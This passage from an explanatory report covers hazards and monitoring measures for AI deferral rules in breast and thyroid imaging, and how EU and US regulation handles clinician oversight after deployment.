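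These studies all base deferral on the score or confidence of a single AI system, so none tests deferral when models conflict. To test that, researchers would need to run at least two independent systems on each mammogram. They could then randomly assign women whose results conflict to either the combined result or a radiologist.

### Five hazards and how to measure them

A hospital that starts using a deferral rule has to keep testing it, because some hazards appear only in daily use.

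| Hazard | How it causes harm | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Confident shared error | The predictors agree on a wrong result, so the system doesn't defer | Error rate in a random sample of results the system passed on |
| Needless deferral | A doctor spends time on a case the system had right | Share of deferred cases in which the withheld result matched the final diagnosis |
| Delay | An urgent patient waits for a decision | Time from deferral to decision, including the slowest 5% of cases |
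| Unread queue | Nobody opens the deferred case | Share of deferred cases without a decision at the time limit |
| Drift | Patients, equipment or habits change, and the thresholds no longer fit | Share of cases deferred each week, and error rates in recent confirmed diagnoses |

The random sample is the only item in the table that can quickly reveal when the models confidently agree on a wrong answer. The doctors who review it shouldn't see the models' outputs, or they may repeat the models' mistakes. If they find no errors in 299 cases, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such results are wrong. To count needless deferrals, the hospital has to store the results it withholds and compare them with a final diagnosis that doesn't depend on them, such as one from a biopsy or a later scan.

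Drift can cause a backlog of deferred cases. Suppose a clinic takes 100 thyroid images a day, expects to defer 31 and has enough radiologist time to read 40. If the images change and the share deferred rises to 63%, as it did in the study by Sadib and colleagues, 23 images go unread each day. After ten working days the backlog is 230 images, which would take the radiologists nearly six days to read.

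The share of cases deferred is a practical early warning of drift because the hospital knows it the same day, while confirmed diagnoses can take months. It won't reveal every kind of drift. If a new scanner causes all the models to make the same errors, they may still agree and the deferral rate may not change.

A trial run can detect some drift before it affects patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how Google's mammography system ran on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites without influencing care. The data differed enough from the earlier test data that the system needed new thresholds.

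### Oversight after launch

Hospitals may not be making these measurements. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after launch. Yesil's conclusion that oversight ends once the software goes live goes further than this finding, because a project may have had oversight that its published study didn't mention.

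The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will impose further requirements on high-risk AI, which includes AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment. Developers will have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Developers will also have to monitor performance after launch, and hospitals will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act set August 2027 as the starting date for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. The EU's medical device regulation already requires manufacturers to collect safety and performance data throughout a device's life.

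In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices but has no general rule that a clinician must check every AI output. In 2018 it authorised a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves, but the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. Manufacturers of regulated devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions.

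Neither the European nor the American rules set a general limit on how long a deferred case may wait. Incident reports may also miss the harm from a slow queue. If a patient is diagnosed too late because nobody opened a deferred case, the software has still worked as designed, and the hospital may not connect the delay with the deferral rule.
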